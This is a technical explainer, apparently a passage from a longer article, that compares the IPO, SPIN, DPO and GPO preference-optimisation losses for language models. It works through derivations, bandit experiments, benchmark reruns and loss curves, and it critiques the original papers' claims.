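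The same labels would push a separate reward model towards infinite rewards too, but Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF may suffer less because developers regularise reward models in practice. A regularised reward model underfits its data, so its rewards stay finite and smaller than unanimous labels would imply. The KL penalty in the next stage then has a finite reward to balance. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection. The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it with an experiment. Fisch and colleagues build on the idea by training the policy's implicit rewards to match the finite scores of an explicit reward model.

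### From win rates to single labels

With w as the reward, the closed form gives π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/β). For any two responses, the optimal log-ratio gap is therefore

h*(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′))/β.

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1/β, even when every preference is unanimous.

It would be possible to estimate the win rates and then run reinforcement learning with them as rewards, but Azar and colleagues note that both steps can be costly. They turn the equation into a regression instead:

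1. Draw y and y′ independently from μ and minimise the average of [h(y, y′) − (w(y) − w(y′))/β]². This loss is zero at π*.
2. The win rates are unknown, so replace their difference with a single label I, which is 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 otherwise. The loss becomes the average of [h(y, y′) − I/β]².
3. Count each recorded pair in both orders. With the preferred response first, the label is 1 and the term is (h − 1/β)². With the rejected response first, the label is 0, the gap is −h, and the term is h². The mean of the two is (h − 1/(2β))² plus a constant.

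The result is the IPO loss:

L(π) = average of (h − 1/(2β))².

The published algorithm also multiplies the loss by β, which doesn't move the minimum. Using both orders makes the estimate of the loss less noisy.

The substitution in step 2 is valid only on average over all pairs, not for each pair separately. For example, if two responses are equally good, their win rates differ by 0, but the label averages 0.5.

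To see why, write ℓ(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that h = ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′), and expand the squares in steps 1 and 2. Both contain the same h² term, and the terms without h don't depend on the policy. That leaves the average of h times the target, where the common factor 1/β can be ignored:

- **With single labels**, the target is I. Against a random opponent, y wins with probability w(y), so ℓ(y)I contributes the average of ℓ(y)w(y). The label is also 1 when y′ loses, which happens with probability 1 − w(y′), so ℓ(y′)I contributes the average of ℓ(y′)(1 − w(y′)). Since y and y′ have the same distribution, subtracting the second from the first gives the average of ℓ(y)(2w(y) − 1).
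- **With win rates**, the product is (ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′))(w(y) − w(y′)). The terms that pair each response's ℓ with its own w contribute the average of 2ℓ(y)w(y). In the cross terms, independence allows ℓ and w to be averaged separately. The average win rate of μ against itself is 1/2, so the cross terms contribute minus the average of ℓ(y). The total is again the average of ℓ(y)(2w(y) − 1).

The two losses therefore differ only by a constant, so the same policy minimizes both. The argument assumes that both responses come independently from the same μ. Datasets that pair the best of several samples with the worst, or one model's answers with another's, don't meet this condition, so minimizing the IPO loss on them may not give the policy that the win rates define.

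A second condition is that μ and π_ref give nonzero probability to the same responses. Azar and colleagues give a counterexample with three responses that are equally likely under the reference, where the data contain only the first two. The loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities but leaves the probability of the third free, so infinitely many policies reach the minimum. No dataset comes close to covering everything a language model could write, and DPO has the same problem with missing responses.

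### What the target does during training

*Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) multiplies out the square and scales by β, which gives βh² − h plus a constant. Up to a constant, the second term is the unlikelihood objective described earlier, and the squared term limits how far it raises h. The pull on h is proportional to its distance from 1/(2β), so it weakens as h approaches the target and reverses beyond it. DPO's pull also weakens as h grows, but it never reverses on a pair whose labels all agree.

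In the earlier worked example, with β = 0.1, IPO's target is h = 5. The pair has already reached that target, so its loss is zero and it no longer affects training, whereas DPO would keep increasing h.

A pair can have zero loss while the policy is still more likely to write the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) rewrites the loss to show that it pushes the policy's log-ratio between the two responses towards the reference's log-ratio plus 1/(2β). In this example, the reference's log-ratio was −10, so the target is −5, which still favours the rejected response. A policy with zero IPO loss favours the rejected response whenever the reference favours it by more than 1/(2β).

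*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) raises a different objection, that IPO's single target is too large for pairs that are nearly tied and too small for pairs with a clear winner. The objection holds if each pair has one label and the network can fit each pair separately. But IPO's derivation relies on responses appearing in many comparisons. The targets for those comparisons then conflict, and the best compromise reflects the average win rates. Language-model datasets contain few repeated responses, so any such averaging has to come from the network generalizing across similar responses.

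IPO's loss, like DPO's, depends only on h. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO doesn't keep each response's probability close to its reference value.

IPO has an explicit solution for a log-linear policy, in which each response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a normalising constant. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that the problem then becomes ordinary linear regression, with 1/(2β) as the value to predict for every pair. Changing β multiplies all the fitted weights by the same factor.

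### The two-response case

Suppose there are only two responses, y₁ and y₂, μ and π_ref are uniform, and y₁ beats y₂ with probability p. Half of the time, y₁ is compared with itself and wins with probability 0.5, so its average win rate is 0.25 + p/2. The average win rate of y₂ is 0.75 − p/2. The difference is p − 0.5, so IPO's optimal gap is (p − 0.5)/β, while DPO's is log(p/(1 − p))/β.

| Probability that y₁ wins | DPO: optimal h | IPO: optimal h | DPO: probability of y₁ at β = 1 | IPO: probability of y₁ at β = 1 |
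|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.39/β | 0.30/β | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 4.60/β | 0.49/β | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0.50/β | 1 | 0.62 |

Moving from 99% agreement to unanimity barely changes the gap under IPO but makes it infinite under DPO. Raising β to 10 lowers the last IPO entry to 0.51, close to the reference, but DPO's remains 1.

Misleading samples can still distort IPO's target. If a pair with a true win probability of 0.8 gets five identical labels, the target becomes 0.50/β instead of 0.30/β, which is two-thirds too large. But the error is bounded, and a larger β shrinks it.

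The table also shows that the same β regularises IPO more strongly than DPO. Near p = 0.5, the log-odds are about 4(p − 0.5), so DPO needs roughly four times IPO's β to produce the same gap. The ratio is even larger for clearer preferences. An experiment that runs both methods at β = 0.1 therefore lets DPO move further from the reference model than IPO.

IPO's gap also depends on the other responses in the data. Suppose raters choose A over B 88% of the time. If A and B are the only responses and equally common, IPO's gap is 0.38/β. Now suppose nine out of ten draws from μ are poor responses that both A and B almost always beat. Both win rates are then close to 1, so the gap shrinks to about 0.04/β. DPO's optimal gap stays at 2/β, provided Bradley-Terry holds and the data are plentiful.

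The choice of μ can even change which response IPO ranks first. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that when one response beats every other, no fixed μ guarantees that IPO will rank it first. For example, suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B always beats C. With uniform μ, A's average win rate is 0.51 and B's is 0.66, so IPO favours B even though most raters prefer A to B. This can't happen under Bradley-Terry, because IPO then preserves the order of the rewards for any μ.

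DPO has the same problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with unlimited data, DPO's ranking of responses by π/π_ref also follows their average win rates. In one of the paper's examples, with two groups of raters and three responses, raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two. IPO maximises the same win rates, so its ranking also reverses. When both methods fit the same ample data, drawn independently from μ, they rank responses in the same order but move the policy by different amounts.

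### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandit problems, in which there is no prompt and the policy is a set of probabilities over a fixed list of responses.

The first experiment has three responses and three recorded choices: A over B, B over C, and A over C. DPO put all the probability on A at every β tested, while IPO stayed spread out when β was large. The observed average win rates of A, B and C are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, so with a uniform reference and β = 1, IPO's optimum gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. At β = 0.1, A gets 0.96, so IPO also becomes nearly deterministic when β is small enough.

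The second experiment includes a response, C, that never wins. The paper reports that DPO drives C's probability to zero at any β, while IPO lowers it gradually as β falls. However, the printed dataset, D3, contains only two choices, A over B and B over A, and C doesn't appear. With this data, both losses are lowest when the gap between A and B is zero, and C's parameter receives no gradient. Starting from a uniform reference, both methods should stay close to uniform, so the reported effect on C doesn't follow from the printed data.

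One possible explanation is that a pair is missing. If the data also contained a choice of B over C, DPO would push C's probability to zero and IPO would leave it at e^(−1/(2β)) times B's probability, which would match the reported behaviour. The general claim about responses that appear and always lose holds either way, because it follows from the losses.

The table below gives the probability that each of the four responses in the third experiment beats each of the others. Some of these preferences are cyclic. The last three columns are calculated from these probabilities, and the averages include each response's comparison with itself.

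| | Beats y₁ | Beats y₂ | Beats y₃ | Beats y₄ | Average win rate | Average log-odds | Fitted Bradley-Terry reward, relative to y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.85 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 | −1.15 | −1.37 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.27 | −1.11 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0 |

Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1, IPO favours y₄, which loses to no other response, while DPO favours y₁. They say y₁'s 99% win rate against y₂ skews DPO's result. But if every pair is equally common in the data, DPO should also favour y₄. In the best Bradley-Terry fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, and responses with higher rewards have higher predicted rates. The response with the highest average win rate therefore gets the highest reward.

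*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) describes the same ranking result for a regularised Bradley-Terry fit. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves the result for equal numbers of comparisons and notes that it may fail otherwise.

The fitted rewards put y₄ ahead of y₁ by 0.85. At β = 0.1 and with a uniform reference, this makes y₄ about 5,000 times as likely as y₁ at DPO's optimum. Using the average log-odds, as in ΨPO, also puts y₄ first, though by a much smaller margin. (The two sets of scores differ because these preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry.)

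Uneven sampling could explain the reported result. For y₁ to overtake y₄, y₂ would have to make up more than 58% of the draws, assuming the responses came independently from μ and the other three were equally common. But IPO would then favour y₁ too, and the paper mentions no such skew. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that the two methods favour different responses. The calculated optima do differ in concentration, with y₄ getting a probability of 0.78 under IPO and more than 0.999 under DPO.

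An experiment in the appendix uses sparse data, closer to what language models learn from. It has 1,000 responses, a uniform reference, and 1,000 recorded choices between random pairs. Raters like all the responses equally, so the correct policy is uniform. Each response appears about twice on average, and by chance roughly 23% of the responses have only wins and another 23% have only losses. At low β, both IPO and DPO fitted this noise. As β rose, IPO moved close to uniform, while DPO continued to favour responses that happened to win and gave those that happened to lose almost zero probability. In a version with 100 responses and between 100 and 1,000 choices, both methods approached the correct policy as the data grew, but IPO needed far fewer choices.

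This is good evidence that β still restrains IPO when the data are sparse. But the correct answer was the reference policy, so a method that learned nothing would have scored perfectly. A fairer test would include real differences between the responses and tune β separately for each method.

None of Azar and colleagues' experiments involves a language model, and they leave that test to future work. Their conclusion that the experiments are "sufficient to prove" that IPO is better suited than DPO to learning from sampled preferences is therefore too strong.

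## SPIN: training against the model's own earlier answers

Unlike IPO, SPIN keeps DPO's loss, but it trains on demonstrations instead of rated pairs. Chen and colleagues designed SPIN for a model that has finished supervised fine-tuning and gains nothing from repeating it.

A fine-tuned model can still write worse answers than the ones it trained on. Asked how people in Southampton commute, the starting model in the SPIN paper replied that 55% drive, 23% use public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk, figures it may well have invented. The demonstration for the same prompt contains no percentages, only a disclaimer about current data and a remark that buses have historically been the most popular choice. SPIN turns the two answers to each prompt into a preference pair.

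### One round

Let p_t be the model at the start of a round, and p_data the distribution that the demonstrations come from. A round has five steps:

1. Take prompts and their demonstrations from the fine-tuning set.
2. Sample one answer to each prompt from p_t.
3. Pair the two answers, with the demonstration as the preferred one and the sample as the rejected one.
4. Train the model on these pairs with DPO's loss, −log σ(βh), using a frozen copy of p_t as the reference.
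5. Use the trained model as both sampler and reference in the next round.

*NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a toolkit for training language models, implements SPIN in this way. It uses the same loss code as DPO and updates the reference model only at the end of each round.

SPIN is only partly offline because step 2 has the model generate new answers each round. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, generating 50,000 answers on eight A100 GPUs took about 1.5 hours per round, while training took 4.3 hours in the first round and 8.6 hours in each later round.

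The reference model changes each round, so β controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the previous round's model rather than the original fine-tuned one. Over several rounds, the policy can therefore drift far from the original.

### The game behind the loss

Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game between two versions of the same language model. The main player's goal is to distinguish demonstrations from model output, and the opponent's goal is to produce output that the main player can't distinguish from a demonstration.

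**The main player** is a scoring function f(x, y), which should be high for demonstrations and low for samples from p_t. The simplest approach would be to maximise the average difference between the two scores. That objective has no upper limit, because f can always assign samples an even lower score. Chen and colleagues instead minimise the average of

−log σ(f(x, y) − f(x, y′)),

where y is the demonstration and y′ the sample. This logistic loss flattens out once the scores are far apart.

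**The opponent** is the next policy. It should produce answers that score well under f without moving too far from p_t, so it maximises

E[f(x, y)] − β KL(π || p_t).

This is the RLHF objective with f as the reward and p_t as the reference. The closed form gives the best opponent at once:

π(y|x) ∝ p_t(y|x) exp(f(x, y)/β).

For an arbitrary f, the network may be unable to represent this distribution. Chen and colleagues therefore consider only scoring functions of the form f = β log(π/p_t), where π is a policy that the network can represent. Substituting this f into the closed form gives π. The policy inside the best scoring function is therefore the best opponent, so one training run finds both. Substituting the same f into the main player's loss gives −log σ(βh).

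The derivation also works with other decreasing, convex losses, such as the hinge loss, but only the logistic loss gives DPO's formula. Generative adversarial networks, an older method for training image generators, use a similar contest but usually train two separate networks.

*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) arrives at SPIN from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that explains an expert's behaviour. In Zeng and colleagues' version, the aim is to find the reward r whose KL-penalised optimal policy makes the demonstrations most likely. By the closed form, a demonstration's log-probability under that policy is log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x). The first term is fixed, so increasing the total requires raising the demonstration's reward or reducing Z. The gradient of log Z is an average over the policy's own answers, so reducing Z means lowering the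 rewards of the answers it currently generates. This is a good reason to use the model's own output as the rejected answers, instead of bad answers from elsewhere.

### Where the process comes to rest

Chen and colleagues prove that the process stops when the model matches the demonstrations. If p_t equals p_data, demonstrations and samples come from the same distribution, so any two answers are equally likely to appear in either order. Swapping the two answers changes a policy's gap from h to −h. Because the loss is convex, the average of its values at βh and −βh is at least its value at zero, which is log 2. The current model already achieves log 2, so no policy can do better.

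The theorem states that if p_t differs from p_data, some choice of β allows a policy with a lower loss than p_t. The exact solution shows that this holds for every β when the loss is logistic and the set of policies is unrestricted.

To find that solution, suppose someone shuffles a demonstration and a sample and asks which is which. By Bayes' rule, the probability that y is the demonstration and y′ the sample is

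p_data(y) p_t(y′) / [p_data(y) p_t(y′) + p_data(y′) p_t(y)] = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r(y) = log(p_data(y)/p_t(y)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which DPO has to assume but which here follows from the way SPIN builds its pairs. With this r as the reward, the closed form gives the paper's second theorem:

p_next(y|x) ∝ p_t(y|x) · (p_data(y|x)/p_t(y|x))^(1/β).

The update shifts probability towards answers that are more common among the demonstrations than in the model's output. This holds if the data is unlimited, the loss is minimised exactly and the network can represent the resulting distribution.

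At β = 1, p_t cancels and a single ideal round reaches p_data. This distribution also minimises the supervised fine-tuning loss, so under ideal conditions SPIN and supervised fine-tuning reach the same result. SPIN can therefore only have an advantage when training is imperfect. One plausible reason for an advantage is that supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of demonstrations, while SPIN also lowers the probability of answers the model tends to write.

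### Why a resting point does not guarantee convergence

Whether the ideal updates converge to p_data depends on β, although Chen and colleagues conclude from the second theorem that training "naturally converges" to it. For any two answers, define the error as the difference between their log-odds under the model and their log-odds among the demonstrations. Taking logarithms of the update shows that each ideal round multiplies this error by 1 − 1/β.

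For β above 1, the error shrinks steadily. Between 0.5 and 1, it changes sign each round but still shrinks. At exactly 0.5, the model swings back and forth forever, and below 0.5, each overshoot is larger than the last.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. A makes up 60% of the demonstrations, and the model starts by giving each answer a probability of 50%. The table shows A's probability after each ideal round.

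| β | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | Below 10⁻¹⁴ | Almost 1 |

Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 for the first three rounds, where each ideal update would multiply the error by −9. They raised β to 5 for the fourth and last round, where an ideal update would remove a fifth of the error. They note that a larger β makes training more stable as the model nears p_data.

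The SPIN paper's runs did not diverge, presumably because training stopped long before it reached the ideal update. Each round starts at p_t with h = 0. At β = 0.1, the ideal update would move the policy ten times as far from p_t, in log-odds, as p_data is. In the example, a run that covered a tenth of that distance would land exactly on the 60% target. But the loss keeps falling beyond that point, so minimizing it would not stop the policy there. How far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the number of updates. The peak learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the first two rounds and 10⁻⁷ in the last two, and two epochs on 50,000 pairs at a batch size of 64 come to only about 1,560 updates.

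Stopping early is even more important with a finite dataset. Each pair has only one label, so the preference looks unanimous, and SPIN overfits to it as DPO does.

The experiments also departed from the algorithm in the theorems. From the second round on, Chen and colleagues added the previous round's pairs to the new ones, for a total of 100,000 pairs. Half of the rejected answers then came from an older model, so training would still change a model that already matched p_data unless the older model matched it too.

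### The original experiments

Chen and colleagues started with zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral 7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 dialogues. They drew 50,000 prompts from the same set, keeping only the first exchange of each dialogue, and trained for two epochs per round.

The SPIN paper tests the method on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which include GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MMLU (academic knowledge). It also uses MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores answers to open-ended questions out of 10.

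| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average of six | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 58.14 | 5.94 |
| One more epoch of supervised fine-tuning | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 | 57.23 | n/a |
| SPIN, round 1 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 60.80 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 62.12 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 62.97 | 6.78 |
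| SPIN, round 4 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | 63.16 | n/a |
| DPO on 62,000 preference pairs | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | 61.31 | n/a |
| SPIN, then DPO | 37.98 | 60.07 | 59.68 | 64.05 | n/a |

The average rose by 2.66 points in the first round, 1.32 in the second, 0.85 in the third and 0.19 in the fourth. GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of the total gain, while scores on MMLU and Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell slightly. Chen and colleagues take the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached a limit. But they cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and made β fifty times larger in the last, and both changes would shrink the gains even if the model had not reached a limit.

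The DPO model in the table started from the same checkpoint and trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers judged by GPT-4. SPIN used no new prompts or judgements, yet it was half a point behind the DPO model after one round and ahead after two. This is impressive, though the comparison covers a single DPO model. Running DPO after SPIN raised the average score by another 0.89 points and the TruthfulQA score by about five, so the preference pairs still contained useful information that the demonstrations did not.

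Chen and colleagues also tested whether longer training could replace new rounds. When they extended the first round, most of the gain came in the first two epochs. Further epochs helped a little, but the model never reached its round 2 performance. Fresh samples therefore seem to help, although round 2 also used twice as many pairs.

The published sample answers are more mixed. The starting model wrongly treated two addresses in Bonn as the same place, and the models from rounds 2 and 3 correctly told them apart. On a question about the economy of Horsham, an English town, the demonstration declines to give figures. The round 3 model gave growth forecasts of 2.3% and 2.8% and attributed them to a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC. SPIN had evidently not taught it to avoid precise figures on such questions.

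### Reruns by other teams

Two teams reran SPIN while developing successors to it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, used the same Zephyr model and a Mistral 7B model that had not been fine-tuned. They averaged scores over ten benchmarks, including IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable instructions such as a minimum length. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, ran the official SPIN code on two newer models and reported scores on the same six benchmarks as Chen and colleagues. Both teams took 50,000 examples from UltraChat200k.

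| Team and model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Zephyr 7B (six benchmarks) | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | n/a |
| Wang and colleagues, Zephyr 7B (ten) | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Wang and colleagues, Mistral 7B (ten) | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5 1.5B (six) | 56.28 | 57.13 | 57.26 | 57.47 | 57.61 | n/a |
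| Li and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B (six) | 63.93 | 64.82 | 64.73 | 64.80 | 64.88 | n/a |

SPIN improved every model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, but by much less than in the original experiments. Llama gained 0.95 points, nearly all of it in the first round, and Qwen gained 1.33. These models had less room to improve on GSM8K, where they started above 50 and Zephyr started at 27. Mistral 7B, which had not been fine-tuned, hardly improved, but SPIN was not designed for such models.

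On a harder set of six benchmarks, SPIN raised Llama's score from 17.69 to 19.60, while DPO on UltraFeedback reached 17.91. For Qwen, DPO scored higher on the original six benchmarks and SPIN scored higher on the harder six. Both teams had an incentive to show SPIN's weaknesses, so a well-tuned SPIN run might score higher than they reported.

The reruns conflict on SPIN's premise that more supervised fine-tuning doesn't help. Li and colleagues also found no benefit from extra epochs. But Wang and colleagues report that fine-tuning on all 200,000 dialogues raised Zephyr's GSM8K score from 25.85 to 42.25 and its ten-benchmark average to 42.01, above SPIN's best. Fine-tuning on only 50,000 dialogues gave an average of 40.65, about the same as SPIN after five rounds. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, another epoch on the same 200,000-dialogue dataset slightly lowered the GSM8K score. The number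 of epochs and other training settings may explain the conflict, but for now SPIN's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is uncertain.

Both teams also found that SPIN could leave the demonstrations with low probability. In Li and colleagues' fourth round, the implicit reward of the demonstrations was negative and kept falling, which means the model was becoming less likely to write them than when the round began. Wang and colleagues found that in the second and third rounds the demonstrations were less likely than the model's own samples. A model that matched the demonstrations would give both the same average log-probability.

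Overshooting alone can cause such a fall. In the two-answer example at β = 0.1, the first ideal round lowers the average log-probability of the demonstrations from −0.69 to −1.64, because 40% of them are answer B, which the model almost never gives after that round.

Wang and colleagues instead attribute the unstable scores to samples that are identical to the demonstration. For these, h is zero for every policy, so the loss is constant and all policies are equally good. That is true of identical texts, but two distributions can match while individual answers still differ, and the convexity argument then makes p_t the unique minimum. Noise is a more likely cause. Near the resting point, the labels contain almost no information about quality, but the model can still lower its training loss by memorising them.

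### Repairs

SPIN's successors mostly try to stop the policy from drifting between rounds. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) adds a KL penalty for moving away from the base model and draws rejected answers from a mixture of past policies. Both changes improved performance, as did fictitious play, a game-theory technique in which a player responds to all of the opponent's past moves, not only the latest.

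Wang and colleagues' method, T-SPIN, keeps one answer to each prompt from the initial model. An extra loss term favours the current model's answer over the initial one, so the policy still has a training signal when demonstrations and new samples become hard to distinguish. T-SPIN also drops the reference model, so the reward is the policy's log-probability. Its average score rose in every round, to 43.47 for Zephyr and 45.02 for Mistral. Without the extra term, Zephyr reached 41.79.

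Li and colleagues used samples from the three most recent models as rejected answers and gave a demonstration's reward six times the weight when that reward was negative. The demonstrations then became more likely during training, as intended. The benchmark gains over SPIN were small, with final averages of 65.77 for Llama and 57.76 for Qwen.

### The ceiling set by the demonstrations

Chen and colleagues present SPIN as a way for a weak model to become strong without human feedback or help from a stronger model beyond the fine-tuning set. They call the demonstrations in that set human-annotated, but report that the UltraChat dialogues came from OpenAI's Turbo models. In these experiments, SPIN therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate a commercial system more closely, and the comparison with DPO was between learning from OpenAI models' answers and learning from GPT-4's judgements.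 The results support the narrower claim that SPIN can extract more from existing demonstrations without new labels.

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen on GSM8K's own training set, which has human-written solutions. Four rounds of SPIN raised accuracy on the test problems from 51.25% to 54.59%. SPIN can therefore work without a stronger model's answers. It's unclear how much of the gain is due to SPIN, though, because the main comparison is with the starting model rather than one fine-tuned on the same solutions.

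The demonstrations also limit what SPIN can achieve, whoever writes them. The training target is p_data, so a perfectly trained model would be only as good as its demonstrations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling and suggest a target that changes over time as a way past it. Li and colleagues report the same limit for their own method. The trained model can still outscore the model that wrote the demonstrations on a benchmark, for example if imitation improves the format of answers it already knew, but the objective does not optimize for this.

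The ceiling follows from how SPIN labels its pairs. It always prefers the demonstration to the model's answer, so it trains against the model's answer even when that answer is better. *FormulaSPIN* (2026), which adapts SPIN to writing spreadsheet formulas, gives an example in which the demonstration is SUM(A1:A5) and the model writes A1+A2+A3+A4+A5. Both give the same result, but SPIN treats the second as a mistake. *FormulaSPIN* runs the formulas to separate real errors from differences in style. This works because a program can check a formula's result, but there is no such test for an answer to a question about commuting in Southampton.

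## How the three objectives differ

In DPO, IPO and SPIN, the loss on a pair depends on the policy only through the log-ratio gap h. DPO and SPIN apply the same function to h, and IPO applies a different one. The methods also differ in where the two responses come from and which model serves as the reference. This table gives the ideal policies under the assumption of unlimited data.

| | DPO | IPO | SPIN |
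|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | The rater's choice | The rater's choice | A demonstration |
| Rejected response | The other stored response | The other stored response | The model's own answer, sampled anew each round |
| Reference | Fixed | Fixed | The model from the previous round |
| Loss on one pair | −log σ(βh) | (h − 1/(2β))² | −log σ(βh) |
| Gap with the lowest loss | Infinite | 1/(2β) | Infinite |
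| Ideal policy | ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β), where r is the Bradley-Terry reward | ∝ π_ref · exp(w/β), where w is the average win rate | ∝ p_t · (p_data/p_t)^(1/β) after one round |
| Effect of a larger β | Keeps the ideal policy closer to the reference, unless preferences are unanimous | Lowers the target for every pair | Shortens each round's ideal step, but the resting point is still p_data |

### The loss curves at β = 0.1

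The last two columns below show how strongly gradient descent pushes h upwards, as a multiple of the push at h = 0. A negative number means a downward push. The sizes of the losses aren't comparable across methods, because multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum.

| h | DPO and SPIN: loss | IPO: loss | DPO and SPIN: push | IPO: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 5.007 | 3,025 | 1.99 | 11 |
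| −5 | 0.974 | 100 | 1.24 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 225 | 0.24 | −3 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 2,025 | 0.01 | −9 |

An easy pair might contain a correct answer and gibberish. The policy soon learns to tell them apart, and training on similar pairs can raise h further. At h = 20, DPO's push has fallen to about a quarter of its starting strength, so harder pairs dominate the update. IPO now pushes h down three times as hard as it pushed h up at the start. This limits how far the policy moves, but it uses training effort on pairs the policy already ranks correctly.

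The length of training matters more for DPO than for IPO. Suppose gradient descent could change each gap directly, without going through parameters shared by many pairs. DPO's gap would then grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so reaching h = 50 would take about 18 times as many steps as reaching h = 20. A short run therefore won't take DPO's gap very far. IPO's gap settles at 5 however long training lasts.

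A mislabelled pair tends to have a negative h if the policy has learned the right preference from other examples. Houliston, Pace and colleagues warn that DPO makes strong updates on such pairs (*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, 2024). But DPO's push cannot exceed twice its starting value, while IPO's keeps growing with the distance from the target. At h = −50, IPO pushes much harder than DPO towards the wrong answer, though gaps this large should be rare under IPO because it holds correctly labelled pairs near 5. With enough training, DPO would keep increasing the mislabelled pair's gap, while IPO would stop at 5. Houliston and colleagues propose weakening the updates on pairs whose rewards are uncertain, which improved on plain DPO in tests with GPT-2 Medium, a small model.

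Within each round, SPIN's updates weaken as the gap grows, as in DPO. The next round starts with new rejected answers and every gap back at zero, so the updates return to their initial strength. SPIN therefore keeps updating on a demonstration even if the model learned to favour it in an earlier round.

### Generalized Preference Optimization

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) places DPO and IPO in one family of losses. It treats each pair as a classification problem, in which the task is to predict the winner and βh is the score. Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of wrong predictions, because that count is flat almost everywhere, so statisticians usually minimise a convex function f of the score instead. Generalized Preference Optimization (GPO) minimises the average of f(βh), and each choice of f gives a different method.

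Tang and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest GPO loss is the optimal KL-penalised policy for the reward function that minimises the loss defined by the same f. The choice of f therefore determines what the reward measures. With the logistic loss and Bradley-Terry preferences, this reward is the true reward up to a constant. With the squared loss, it follows the average win rate, which gives another way to derive IPO.

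| Loss | f(z), with z = βh | Method | f″(0)/\|f′(0)\| | Push on h when h is large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | DPO, SPIN | 0.5 | Up, fading |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | IPO | 1 | Down |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | SLiC | 0 | None |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − z)² | New | 1 | None |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | New | 1 | Up, fading |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | New | 0.5 | Up, fading |

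SLiC is an earlier preference method, and its original version also includes a supervised fine-tuning term. The Savage loss doesn't strictly belong in a family of convex losses, because it levels off at 1 when h is very negative. This flattening also makes the loss less sensitive to mislabelled pairs, since a pair that the policy strongly ranks against its label has almost no effect on training.

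The fourth column measures how strongly each loss holds the policy near the reference. When h is small, a smooth loss is approximately

f(0) + f′(0)βh + ½f″(0)β²h².

Since f′(0) is negative, the second term lowers the loss as h rises. The third raises the loss as h moves away from zero in either direction. Together they have the shape of a squared loss, so near the reference every smooth member of the family acts like IPO with β multiplied by f″(0)/|f′(0)|. The approximation doesn't work for the hinge loss, which has no curvature at zero.

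The last column matters more when the policy is further from the reference. Tang and colleagues reran the three-response bandit problem from the IPO paper, in which response A always wins. At β = 1, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses put all the probability on A, while the other three kept the policy closer to the reference. The exponential loss is as strong as the squared loss near zero, but it did not keep the policy spread out because its push never stops.

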